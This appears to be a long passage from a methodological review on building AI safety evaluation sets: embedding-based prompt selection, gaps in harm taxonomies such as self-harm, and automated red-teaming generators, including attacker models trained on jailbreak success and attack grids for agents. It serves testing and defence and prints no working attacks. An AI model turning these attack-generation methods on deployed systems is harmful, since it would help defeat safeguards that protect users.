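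Fine-tuning on known examples didn't close that gap. On a benchmark where finding the right document takes some reasoning, one fine-tuned model retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones. If a team fine-tunes an embedding model on a few dozen seed examples, the seeds may likewise form a neat cluster while new prompts about the same harm don't move closer to them. The team should hold some seeds back from fine-tuning to check for this.

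The theorem by Weller and colleagues matters more if a team expects one embedding to work for every possible search, such as any combination of intent, target and setting. The researchers tested such searches with simple questions about who likes what. In a version with only 46 documents, the top two results from the best embedding models included less than 60% of the right documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, got all 1,000 questions right when it read the 46 documents directly. This is a good reason to have a language model read the prompts, in addition to measuring distances between them.

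### When distances decide which prompts to keep

Kjorvezir and colleagues tested how much selecting prompts by their embeddings changes a benchmark's results. They applied their independent-set method to four capability benchmarks: GPQA and MMLU-Pro (difficult knowledge questions), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following). They used six embedding models, three distance measures, six thresholds and four solvers. For each of 2,563 configurations, they compared how 66 language models ranked on the selected prompts with how they ranked on the full benchmark.

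The two rankings diverged, meaning their rank correlation was below 0.95, in 409 configurations, or about 16%. Nearly two-thirds of these came from IFEval. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that similar embeddings are a weaker sign of similar performance on that benchmark. This makes sense, since an IFEval task is often hard because of a rule about the answer, such as its length, rather than its subject. The same may be true of safety prompts if a model's refusal depends more on intent than on topic.

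Most divergences also came from very small selections. The lowest threshold, which kept 70 prompts on average, accounted for 57% of the divergences, while a higher threshold that kept 429 accounted for 1.5%.

The paper's printed rule joins distant prompts instead of close ones, so it is unclear whether the selected prompts were diverse. For example, suppose two near-copies are 0.1 apart, a third prompt is 0.9 away from both, and the threshold is 0.5. The printed rule joins the third prompt to each near-copy and selects the two near-copies. The intended rule would join the near-copies and select one of them along with the third prompt.

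Under the intended rule, raising the distance threshold adds connections, so the selections should shrink. In the paper they grow, from 70 prompts to 593. This is consistent with the printed rule, but also with a threshold on similarity instead of distance, which would select varied prompts as intended. The paper's comment that high thresholds connect "only highly similar prompts" supports the second explanation. The code is available only on request, so a reader can't tell from the paper which rule was used.

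Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavily reduced sets may leave out prompts that test rare but important capabilities, and that this matters most for safety. Which prompts are at risk depends on the rule used to reduce the set. The intended rule always keeps an isolated prompt but may drop a harmful prompt that has ordinary neighbours. The printed rule would join an isolated prompt to almost every other prompt, so it would be among the first removed.

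### Representations that separate harms better

One remedy is to add information from a model trained on safety. Zhang, Dai and colleagues take a general embedding of each prompt, attach a second list of numbers from inside a small safety model, and cluster prompts on the combined list. They report that the combined list separates XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts better than the general embedding alone. They explain that a linear classifier can draw on either part, but this doesn't guarantee that clustering will.

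For clustering, the result depends on how much weight each part gets. The squared distance between two combined embeddings is

(topic distance)² + w (safety distance)²

where w is a weight that the team chooses. Suppose a harmful prompt and its harmless twin have squared distances of 0.1 for topic and 1 for safety, while two harmful prompts on different topics have 1 and 0.1. With w = 1, both pairs are 1.1 apart, so the clustering has no reason to prefer either grouping. With w = 2, the twins are 2.1 apart and the two harmful prompts only 1.2, so the harmful prompts are more likely to end up together. A very large w would make the clustering forget topics altogether, and the selection would lose variety within each harm.

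A team could also use the internal representations of an ordinary chatbot. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) finds that models with safety training separate harmful prompts from safe ones well. But harmful prompts in an adversarial style overlap with harmless prompts in a similar style, and the models tend to comply with the harmful ones. The representation is therefore least useful for prompts that the model fails to recognise as harmful, which are the most important ones to include in an evaluation set. Using a different model's representation might help, as long as the two models don't have the same weaknesses.

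Another option is to cluster written summaries instead of the prompts, as Clio does. A summary can state explicitly what the user wants to do, to whom and in what setting. This turns a difference in purpose into a difference in wording and topic, which embeddings handle better. Summaries could also help with long conversations, because a late sign of risk takes up a much larger share of a summary than of the transcript. But Clio's published accuracy test measured whether Clio recovered known topics, so the test is weak evidence about intent. The summary will also leave out any hint that the summarising model doesn't detect.

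The most direct remedy is to record the attributes separately. A language model can record each prompt's intent, severity, target and setting, and the team can then select prompts from every combination. Four intents, five targets and five settings give 100 combinations, so a budget of 500 labels allows five for each. This works even if the embedding puts all 100 combinations in the same place, but only for attributes that someone has thought to list.

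Zhu and colleagues combine distance with an explicit attribute, the harm category. Their diversity score averages a candidate's distance to its nearest selected item and how much the candidate would even out the categories, measured by entropy. The second term becomes very small as the set grows. Suppose the taxonomy has six categories and the set is split evenly between two of them. For the first example of a third category, the second term is 0.135 if the set has 10 items, 0.027 if it has 100, and 0.004 if it has 1,000. With 1,000 items, a candidate from one of the two existing categories would score higher if it were just 0.005 farther from its nearest neighbour. A fixed quota for each category avoids this problem.

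### Counting harmful neighbours

Before relying on any of these representations, a team can test it on known harmful prompts by finding each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in the pool and counting how many belong to the same category. Kim and colleagues published a version of this check called "category stickiness". When they ran it on 939 harmful prompts of 12 types, stereotypes and requests for personal information grouped well. Disinformation and hate speech grouped poorly, probably because each covers a wide range of content.

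Their collection contained only harmful prompts, which makes the task easier. A team should use its real pool, ordinary prompts included, and have people label the neighbours. It should also remove near-copies first, since ten versions of one message would give a perfect count. Here is a made-up example with ten known self-harm prompts, which requires at most 100 labels:

| Known prompts | Neighbours about self-harm, out of ten | Average |
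|---|---|---|
| Four explicit statements | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7 |
| Three about eating disorders | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Three hints | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour search found an average of 3.7 self-harm prompts out of ten, compared with an expected 0.004 in ten random prompts if self-harm makes up 0.04% of the pool. But it found none for hints, which the overall average hides. The team could use the search to collect more explicit statements, and perhaps more prompts about eating disorders. For hints, the team should repeat the check with summaries or a safety model's representation and see whether either finds any matches.

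It also helps to write a harmless version of each known harmful prompt and check whether it is closer to the original in the embedding than the nearest other prompt about the same harm is. If it usually is, a cluster around the harm will contain many harmless prompts, and the team should budget for labelling them.

A high count is enough for methods that start from seeds, but not for farthest-point selection, which also needs the whole group to be far from ordinary prompts. The check can only use harmful prompts that someone has already recognised, so a team that has never found a hint won't see a row of zeros for hints in the table.

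## What do harm taxonomies leave out?

Recording each prompt's harm category avoids some limits of embeddings. But harm taxonomies leave out harms that their authors didn't anticipate, and they merge others that a tester might want to separate.

### Where different lists put self-harm

Taxonomies differ even on well-known harms. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) lists 11 categories for the BELLS benchmark and claims that they cover every harm type discussed in the literature. The categories include expert advice and government decision making, but none is named for self-harm or harm to children. The 11 categories in *BELLS-O* (2026) include both. Its self-harm category combines suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, which *HarmProfile* separates.

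A taxonomy can also merge self-harm with another harm. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. It puts severe mental health crises and self-harm in a single category.

| Taxonomy | Categories for self-harm | What a set could lack and still fill every category |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS | None | Self-harm altogether |
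| *BELLS-O* | One | Any two of suicide, self-injury and eating disorders |
| *HarmProfile* | Three | Hints, if it has explicit prompts of all three kinds |
| Rowe and colleagues | One, shared with mental health crises | Self-harm altogether, if it has other crises |

The definitions matter as well as the names. The *BELLS-O* definition mentions promotion and instruction, which fits a user who asks how to hurt themselves. It is less clear whether it fits a user who only hints at being in danger, where the harmful response would be to ignore the hint.

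A second pass can split a merged category, but it can't recover conversations that the first pass filed elsewhere. *Safety Nudges* (2026) sorted conversations into 24 topics, one of which combined physical and mental health, and then used a second prompt to separate the two. The "mental health" label was available only for conversations already filed under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. If the first pass had filed a conversation about depression under relationships, the second could only label it as parental and family advice or as none of the options.

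### The same 100 prompts on a coarse and a fine list

The definitions in *BELLS-O* name several parts of each category, so they can also serve as a more detailed list of harms. The table below uses five of its categories and a made-up evaluation set with 20 prompts per category.

| Category | Prompts | The same prompts, divided by the parts of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 20 | Suicide 14, self-injury 6, eating disorders 0 |
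| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 20 | Chemical 12, biological 8, radiological 0, nuclear 0 |
| Cyber | 20 | Malware 9, exploits 7, unauthorised access 4 |
| Privacy | 20 | Personal-data disclosure 10, doxxing 6, surveillance 4, stalking 0 |
| Harm to minors | 20 | Sexualising 15, endangering 5, exploiting 0 |

The set covers all five categories on the coarse list and 12 of the 17 parts on the finer list, or 71%. If the team also wants every part to appear in both a single message and a long conversation, there are 34 combinations. The set's 100 single messages cover only 12 of those, or 35%.

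Random selection within a category easily produces gaps like these. If 5% of the self-harm prompts in a pool are about eating disorders, a random sample of 20 self-harm prompts has a 36% chance of including none of them. Diversity sampling within the category could help if the embedding separates eating disorder prompts from other self-harm prompts.

Finer lists also cost more. At 50 prompts each, five categories need 250 prompts, 17 need 850, and the 34 combinations need 1,700.

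### Annotators and fixed categories

Even with an unlimited budget, a team would have to stop dividing harm categories at some point, because people find it hard to tell very similar ones apart. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, had people and AI models label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs using 19 harm categories. They found that finer categories were harder to keep separate. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and annotators labelled pairs inconsistently. If 50 prompts carry both labels, they count towards two categories and make the set look broader than it is.

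A list of topics leaves out severity, which Ji and colleagues recorded separately. They rated 72.5% of the unsafe pairs as moderate and 14% as severe. A set could therefore have plenty of prompts in every category but hardly any about severe harms.

Most annotation tasks ask people to sort what they see into given categories. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, also asked for comments. They showed 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them to 637 people, who judged whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The annotators left 5,372 comments, many about things the labels didn't cover. Some wrote that the prompt was racist but the image was fine. Others found a distorted face disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality.

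Annotators also seemed to rank harms. When an image contained nudity, some concentrated on that and passed over stereotypes or violence. In a collection labelled this way, many stereotyped images might count only as sexual content. Wang and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a primary and a secondary label.

A single harm label also doesn't record who is at risk. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated the images' harm to themselves at 0.98 on average, compared with 0.77 for men. The gap persisted after the team removed the sexual and gender-related images.

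However, the comments overrepresent the more vocal annotators. A third of the annotators left none, while 90 left more than 20 each and so wrote at least 35% of the total. The study also used images, and distorted faces have no obvious equivalent in text. Its evidence that people notice harms outside the official categories is more likely to apply to text.

### Categories inherited from older datasets

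Many teams take their harm categories from existing datasets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming sets. Ten reported reusing existing sets, and people who did so often kept the harm definitions that came with them. Some had few alternatives when they started. Others wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier work. That is a good reason to reuse the same prompts, but not to assume that those prompts cover every risk.

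A set's definition of harm can also come from the software used to build it. One participant used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations, then kept only those whose responses Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated unsafe. A prompt had to meet both companies' definitions of harm to get into the set. If either classifier missed a harm, that harm would be missing from the set even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

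Participants then judged the variety of their data by the same categories. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy. Another noticed that BeaverTails, a widely used set, listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of the same one. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that relying on predefined categories overlooks risks outside them. They also found that participants rarely asked which groups, such as children or older adults, were at risk, and that 19 of the 22 participants studied only single-turn exchanges.

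Of two participants who collected real interactions, one fixed 22 categories before starting, which made the assessment systematic but could miss unexpected harms. The other grouped the observed conversations into six types afterwards, which could reveal unexpected harms but relied more on the researcher's judgement.

Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how large AI companies build their private evaluation sets. They do help explain how public sets can end up without a category. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues themselves describe HarmBench's taxonomy as including self-harm. But *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) lists seven categories for HarmBench's standard text prompts, and none is called self-harm. Any self-harm prompts would presumably count as "general harm", which accounts for three of the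 50 prompts in the paper's random sample. A team reusing that sample could easily think it had covered self-harm when it hadn't.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 public safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that prompt reuse was becoming more common. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023.

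The review also describes a trend towards fully synthetic data. In 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, language models wrote all the prompts, and the model was most often some version of GPT-3.5. About half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, in most cases by the researchers who published them. Very few datasets contained naturalistic prompts, meaning ones that real users had sent to a chatbot. Röttger and colleagues worry in particular about vulnerable users with no bad intentions, whom tests built around attacks don't represent.

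Language is another gap, because 113 of the 144 datasets were only in English. One dataset covered 106 languages, but its prompts were machine-translated from English. Translated prompts can test whether a model refuses the same request in Swahili, but they won't include a slur or a scam that exists only among Swahili speakers. Röttger and colleagues found datasets through suggestions on Twitter and Reddit and by following references, so they may have missed some non-English work. The review is also nearly two years old, so it doesn't include newer datasets such as *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic models by dialect and harm category.

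### Checking a list against regulations and incidents

Comparing an evaluation set with a list written for another purpose can reveal missing categories. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies on complying with the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to 22 capabilities and tendencies in the Code. Five had no matching questions, including self-replication and evading human oversight. Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17.

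These gaps partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. The six are mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning, plus one each for social bias and truthfulness. The paper's survey of what developers use also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity test reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, but SecureBio isn't among the six. So the study shows that popular general benchmarks lack these questions, which isn't surprising, but it can't show that nobody was testing for these risks.

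Grouping a taxonomy's items into broader categories can make coverage look much better than it is. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the 22 items under the Code's four main risks and found that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. But they had counted every question about social bias or hallucination, and most of the hallucination questions were ordinary exam questions that a model might get wrong. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

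Regulatory lists also have gaps. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Code's four specified risks barely refer to fundamental rights. Prandi and colleagues' count includes social bias among the four risks only because the team placed it under manipulation. Other teams have to make similar choices. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) places privacy violations under cyber offence, so a question about revealing someone's address could count as a test of hacking risk.

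*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) makes such choices easier to check. It maps 19 benchmarks to specific harms, then maps those harms to the four risks. A reader who disagrees with one link can change it without redoing the rest.

Records of real incidents are another useful check because they describe failures that happened outside a test. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) proposes a child-safety evaluation based on incidents and expert guidance, partly because researchers worry that taxonomies derived from theory or regulation miss how deployed systems fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records how AI agents failed and what harm followed, and compares those failure mechanisms with automatically generated tests to find any that the tests miss. An incident can also serve as a seed example.

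Comparing risks from several sources requires a shared list of categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used one to compare risks that developers mention in model documentation, risks in a research repository maintained at MIT, and incidents in the news. A language model classified each incident three times, and the team kept the categories that came up at least twice. This reduces random errors, but if the list has no category for a harm, all three attempts will misclassify it or leave it out.

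Matching by category can also make coverage look better than it is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US financial regulators. It counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed a risk of the same type, and acknowledges that comparing the text would have counted fewer incidents as covered. Matching an incident to an evaluation set by category has the same problem. A "privacy" incident in which a chatbot helped someone follow a former partner would match a set whose only privacy prompts are about leaked passwords.

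Incident databases also miss many harms. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that they depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A teenager whose eating disorder worsens after months of chatbot advice may never tell a journalist or anyone else. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that the three most commonly cited repositories each use their own harm taxonomy and their own definition of an incident. A recorded incident can therefore confirm that a category belongs on the list, but the absence of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that a category doesn't belong.

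### Why a team still needs a list

A list of harm categories makes some gaps visible. Without one, nobody could have counted the five empty categories in *Bench-2-CoP*. A list also lets a team set a quota for each category so that common harms don't take up the whole budget.

A shared list also lets people compare results. If one developer counts eating disorders as self-harm and another counts them as health advice, their self-harm failure rates measure different things. *SalamahBench* uses a taxonomy from the industry group MLCommons because, it argues, custom definitions make results harder to compare and reproduce. Developers were far from a common standard in 2024, when Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of 29 leading model releases reported safety results, and 11 of those 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data.

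Everyone who uses a shared list of harms has the same gaps. A team can keep the shared categories for comparison and add its own subcategories under them. If it reports self-harm in three parts, readers can still add them up, but they would need the prompts to split a published total themselves.

### Can clustering reveal a category nobody has named?

Clustering can sometimes reveal harms that a taxonomy leaves out, but it only finds groups of similar texts. A person still has to decide whether a group involves a harm, and needs a definition to do so consistently. Anthropic discovered a spam network this way using Clio.

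*When Agents Talk* (2026) clustered posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, into 98 groups. The most popular were about how agents work, questions of identity, and financial trading, which are topics rather than harms. A separate classifier judged risk, and a cybersecurity expert then read the posts in the most serious category. According to the paper, the classifier probably flagged too many posts as coercive or manipulative, so even a harm with a name and a definition can be hard to recognise automatically.

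The choice of texts also limits which harms clustering can reveal. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clustered embeddings of crisis scenarios to look for themes beyond its predefined categories. The scenarios drew on real cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Clusters might reveal a pattern that several of these share, such as growing isolation, but are unlikely to reveal a harm unrelated to all six.

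Rowe and colleagues made the broadest search, using a language model instead of clustering because keyword clusters lack clear names and boundaries. The model extracted short descriptions of harms from the posts, merged similar ones, and organised the result into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. These included some harms that the MIT taxonomy lacks, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. (A prompt can't test that decision, but it can test how a chatbot responds to someone who is grieving.)

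The method was much less suited to rare harms. Merging left about 43,000 descriptions, and Rowe and colleagues passed only the 20,000 most common to the model that drew up the taxonomy, so the rarest 23,000 or so had no influence on it. The final taxonomy fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 categories, partly covered eight and missed three. It didn't explicitly include weapons development, for example. Rowe and colleagues found posts about the missing topics in their data, but too few to form a category.

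The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of posts, but the researchers consider many of those posts routine complaints rather than serious harms. The posts were also hard to classify. Two researchers who checked the model's labels on 60 posts agreed with each other only 71.7% of the time.

A team that finds a promising cluster could borrow the format of Rowe and colleagues' definitions, which describe how a harm comes about, what it does to people, and where the category ends. For example, a cluster might contain prompts in which users ask a chatbot to interpret every message from their partner. Most of these may be harmless requests for advice. The team might define the harm as a chatbot encouraging someone to rely on it for every decision in a relationship, and exclude people who ask once about a confusing text. Two people could then separately apply the definition to prompts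 neither had seen. If they can't agree on which prompts fit, the definition needs more work before anyone uses the category to claim coverage.

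## Can generated prompts fill the empty categories?

Selection can only find prompts already in the pool. If the pool contains no prompts that hint at an eating disorder, people have to write them or generate them with a language model. Generation can fill gaps that a team can name, but it helps much less with harms that nobody has listed. A generator rewarded only for successful attacks also tends to produce similar prompts.

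### Templates with varied attributes

The simplest generator is a template with blanks. A team might write a message about a worrying habit and vary who is speaking (the person with the habit, a parent or a friend), which of three kinds of self-harm it concerns, whether the speaker mentions the self-harm openly or only hints at it, and which of five languages they use. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 prompts. Every combination appears once, however rare it is in real traffic.

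The 90 prompts share one basic structure, though, so they are less varied than you might expect from 90 prompts. A language model can reword them, as GPT-3.5 did with the labelled posts in Hassan and colleagues' study, but rewording doesn't add a situation that the template lacks. A model may also write hints far more obvious than the ones real people drop, so someone who knows how people in distress write should check them.

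### Clustering what the model writes

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, an early study that combined selection with generation, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to red-team a model without starting from a classifier that already recognised its failures. In the first experiment, they sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a small early language model, and grouped them with k-means, using the model's internal activations as embeddings. They then sampled evenly from the clusters, labelled the selected sentences, and trained a classifier on the labels. They used the classifier's score as a reward to train a second model to write prompts.

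This experiment used a ready-made toxicity classifier instead of human judges. The classifier rated less than 1% of the original sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of the responses to the generated prompts.

In the second experiment, the team looked for false statements by GPT-3, and here people did the labelling. While working with the sampled statements, the team found that "true" and "false" weren't enough, because many statements were opinions or too vague to judge. They added a third label, "neither", which applied to 18% of 20,000 statements. A team that fixes its categories before reading any outputs can't make this kind of correction.

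Casper and colleagues clustered the model's outputs instead of users' prompts, so their method could in principle reveal a failure that nobody anticipated when writing prompts. But they didn't list comparing the clustering with random sampling among the study's aims, so it's unclear how much the clustering helped.

### Rewards for being different

The study tested a reward for variety. Without it, the prompt generator ended up producing repetitive strings made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses to them were toxic. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also warns that training for success alone often leads to this kind of collapse.

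In general form, a reward for a prompt x with response y might be

harm(y) + λ · min_z d(x, z)

where z ranges over earlier prompts, d is the distance between embeddings, and λ sets how much novelty counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. A copy of an earlier prompt with a harm score of 0.9 earns 0.9. A new prompt with a harm score of 0.7, at a distance of 0.6 from anything earlier, earns 1.0, so the generator does better by trying something new. If λ were 2, harmless gibberish at a distance of 1 would earn 2.0 and beat both. Farthest-point selection picks junk for the same reason.

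Casper and colleagues measured distances only within the current batch of prompts, so a generator could produce the same varied batch every time and still receive the full reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compares their reward with plain reinforcement learning and with its own curiosity reward.

Novelty rewards have the same limits as embedding distance, and the harm score depends on the accuracy of its classifier. When Casper and colleagues replaced their classifier with one trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the generator produced toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably rated as false. A generator also can't earn a reward for a rare harm that its classifier fails to recognise.

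### One prompt per cell

Quality-diversity search uses a grid instead of a distance measure. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied it to prompts, using a grid with, for example, risk category on one axis and attack style on the other.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, describes the search loop. Each round starts with a stored prompt and a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell, and the search sends the result to the model under test. A judge compares the new prompt with the one already in that cell, and the search keeps whichever works better. Rewriting is useful because a prompt that succeeds in one category often needs only small changes to succeed in another.

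A weak prompt for a rare category is compared only with other prompts in its own cell, so prompts for common harms can't displace it. Quotas protect rare categories in the same way during selection. Both methods have the same limit, since a single "self-harm" row could end up containing only prompts about suicide.

The grid also limits the number of prompts. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the approach to AI agents, uses eight risk categories and eight attack styles. With one prompt in each of the 64 cells, each risk category has eight prompts, far fewer than the 50 that gave only a rough failure rate in the study of technology-facilitated abuse. *Rainbow Teaming* suggests storing several prompts per cell or adding categories. It also lists its fixed, predefined categories as a limitation.

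*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by how compatible their texts are instead of using a grid. This removes the need for a list of categories, but two prompts with similar wording and different intent could end up in the same group.

### Generators narrow as they learn

Recent work has measured how quickly a generator loses variety when it is rewarded only for success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model together and found that the attacker tended to settle on a few framings. A bonus for less predictable wording helped slightly but was hard to tune. The paper suggests rewarding new strategies instead of new words.

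In November 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with different models. In each round of training, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The defender answered, and a classifier judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacker's reward r was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then compared each reward with the others for the same request:

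A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and attacks with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Suppose three of the four successes use the same framing and the fourth uses a new one. All four get the same credit because the formula doesn't reward novelty, so the common framing receives three times as much in total as the new one.

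Tava completed three runs, each with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender. To measure variety, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. The variety score is the average distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's average. A score of 1 means no variety was lost.

| Run | Share of spread retained (95% interval) | Compared at similar prompt lengths | First attack succeeds, before and after |
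|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0%, 77% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their spread while becoming far more successful. Longer prompts explain part of the loss, since they tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. Among prompts of similar length, the loss is roughly 30%.

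The intervals are probably too narrow because they reflect which of the 26 requests happened to be in the test, but not how much another training run might differ. Tava also chose to stop after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75. The measure fluctuates during training (run 1 climbed from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the loss. Still, all three runs ended well below 1, even after the adjustment for length.

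The strategies changed too, though less consistently. An automatic labeller sorted successful attacks into seven families, and no one checked its labels by hand. At the last update, one family accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined why the attacker's prompts become less varied. The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender stayed fixed. After 12 updates it retained 0.50 of its spread, compared with 0.89 when the defender was also learning. This counts against the explanation that the defender kept blocking attacks until few kinds still worked. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than attacks that resembled earlier failures. This fits the idea that rewarding only success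 drives the narrowing.

However, the follow-up ran each condition only once. In the first study, three runs with the same settings ranged from 0.79 to 1.08 after eight updates, so chance could explain part of the gap between 0.50 and 0.89. The follow-up also kept the weight on novelty at zero, so it can't show whether a novelty reward would have prevented the loss.

In both studies, the harmful requests came from a fixed list and the attacker varied only how each request was made, so no harm category could disappear from its output. The narrowing therefore affects variety within a category, which is the strictest of the three standards for covering a rare harm. A generator that also generates its own subjects could lose whole categories too.

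### What the instructions ask for

Whoever writes a generator's instructions usually chooses the subjects of its prompts. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others were limited to one risk and defined its subcategories.

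The team then tested how much this matters. They took five real instruction templates and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team tried each one on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 were usable. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, according to an automated judge.

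| Harm named in the instructions | Broad area only | Narrower area | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Naming the harm more precisely lowered the attack success rate for two kinds of harm but not for the third. A team that names a rare harm precisely and gets few successful attacks therefore can't conclude that the model is safe. Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31).

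Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. The second result may concern a team that plans to paste definitions from its harm taxonomy into a generator's instructions, though the evidence comes from only five templates, which also differed in other ways and didn't vary examples or definitions independently.

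Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is decided by design rather than discovered. That is sensible, but their experiment doesn't test it directly, because every version named a kind of harm and they measured the success rate rather than the number of different harms found. A direct test would give some generators an instruction that names no harm and count the categories their prompts cover.

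### Nine categories out of nine

Papers on generators often report high coverage. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that tests AI agents which keep instructions and memories from one task to the next. The system builds each test from a combination of nine risk categories and 12 attack strategies. Its first 500 successful attacks covered all the categories and strategies.

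Li and colleagues chose both lists and gave them to the generator. They say that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings, so theirs counts the examples of each combination and prioritizes those with few. Reaching every category is then not very hard. Even a category with only 1% of the successes would have a 99% chance of appearing among 500.

The figure also depends on how finely one divides the space. The system distinguishes two stages of an attack and five places where an agent stores information, so there are 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 combinations. The team built a fixed benchmark of 330 cases from the results. Thirty of these fall outside the stages and storage places, so the other 300 can cover at most 300 of the 1,080 combinations.

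| Space | Size | Covered by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 9 | 100% |
| Attack strategies | 12 | 100% |
| Pairs of category and strategy | 108 | 93% |
| Pairs divided by stage and storage place | 1,080 | At most 28% |

These percentages would not change if the list had left out a serious harm, because only listed categories can be counted as empty.

The benchmark's contents also depend on the model used to check them. Li and colleagues normally kept a case only if the attack worked on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If that model resisted a certain kind of attack, the benchmark would contain few examples of it, even if other models were vulnerable.

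High coverage can mislead even inside the grid. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove that the share of cells covered puts no limit on how bad the worst uncovered cell is, because a search can cover every cell except the worst one. They studied models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, but their argument applies to any grid.

They illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severity scores, the highest of which was 1. When the search had covered 82% of the cells, the most severe uncovered cell scored 0.95. At 96% coverage, the most severe one left scored 0.62. For a team worried about rare, severe harms, the uncovered 4% could matter more than the cells already covered.

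Shihab and Afrin also distinguish the cells a search has tried from the cells where it found a failure. If a report counts only successful attacks, a category where the model withstood 200 attempts looks the same as a category the search never tried. Publishing the number of attempts per cell would show the difference.

Their worst-case guarantee uses distances instead of cells. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every tested example has a severity of at most ε, then the worst possible severity is at most ε + Lr, where r is the covering radius that core-set selection is meant to reduce. Like Sener and Savarese's bound, this bound is weak when harmless and harmful prompts lie close together, because L is then very large.

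### Many responses to one prompt

When a model fails only occasionally on a prompt that testers already have, they need to sample more responses to that prompt rather than add new prompts. If 1% of the responses are harmful, testers have a 15% chance of seeing at least one failure in 16 independent attempts and a 47% chance in 64.

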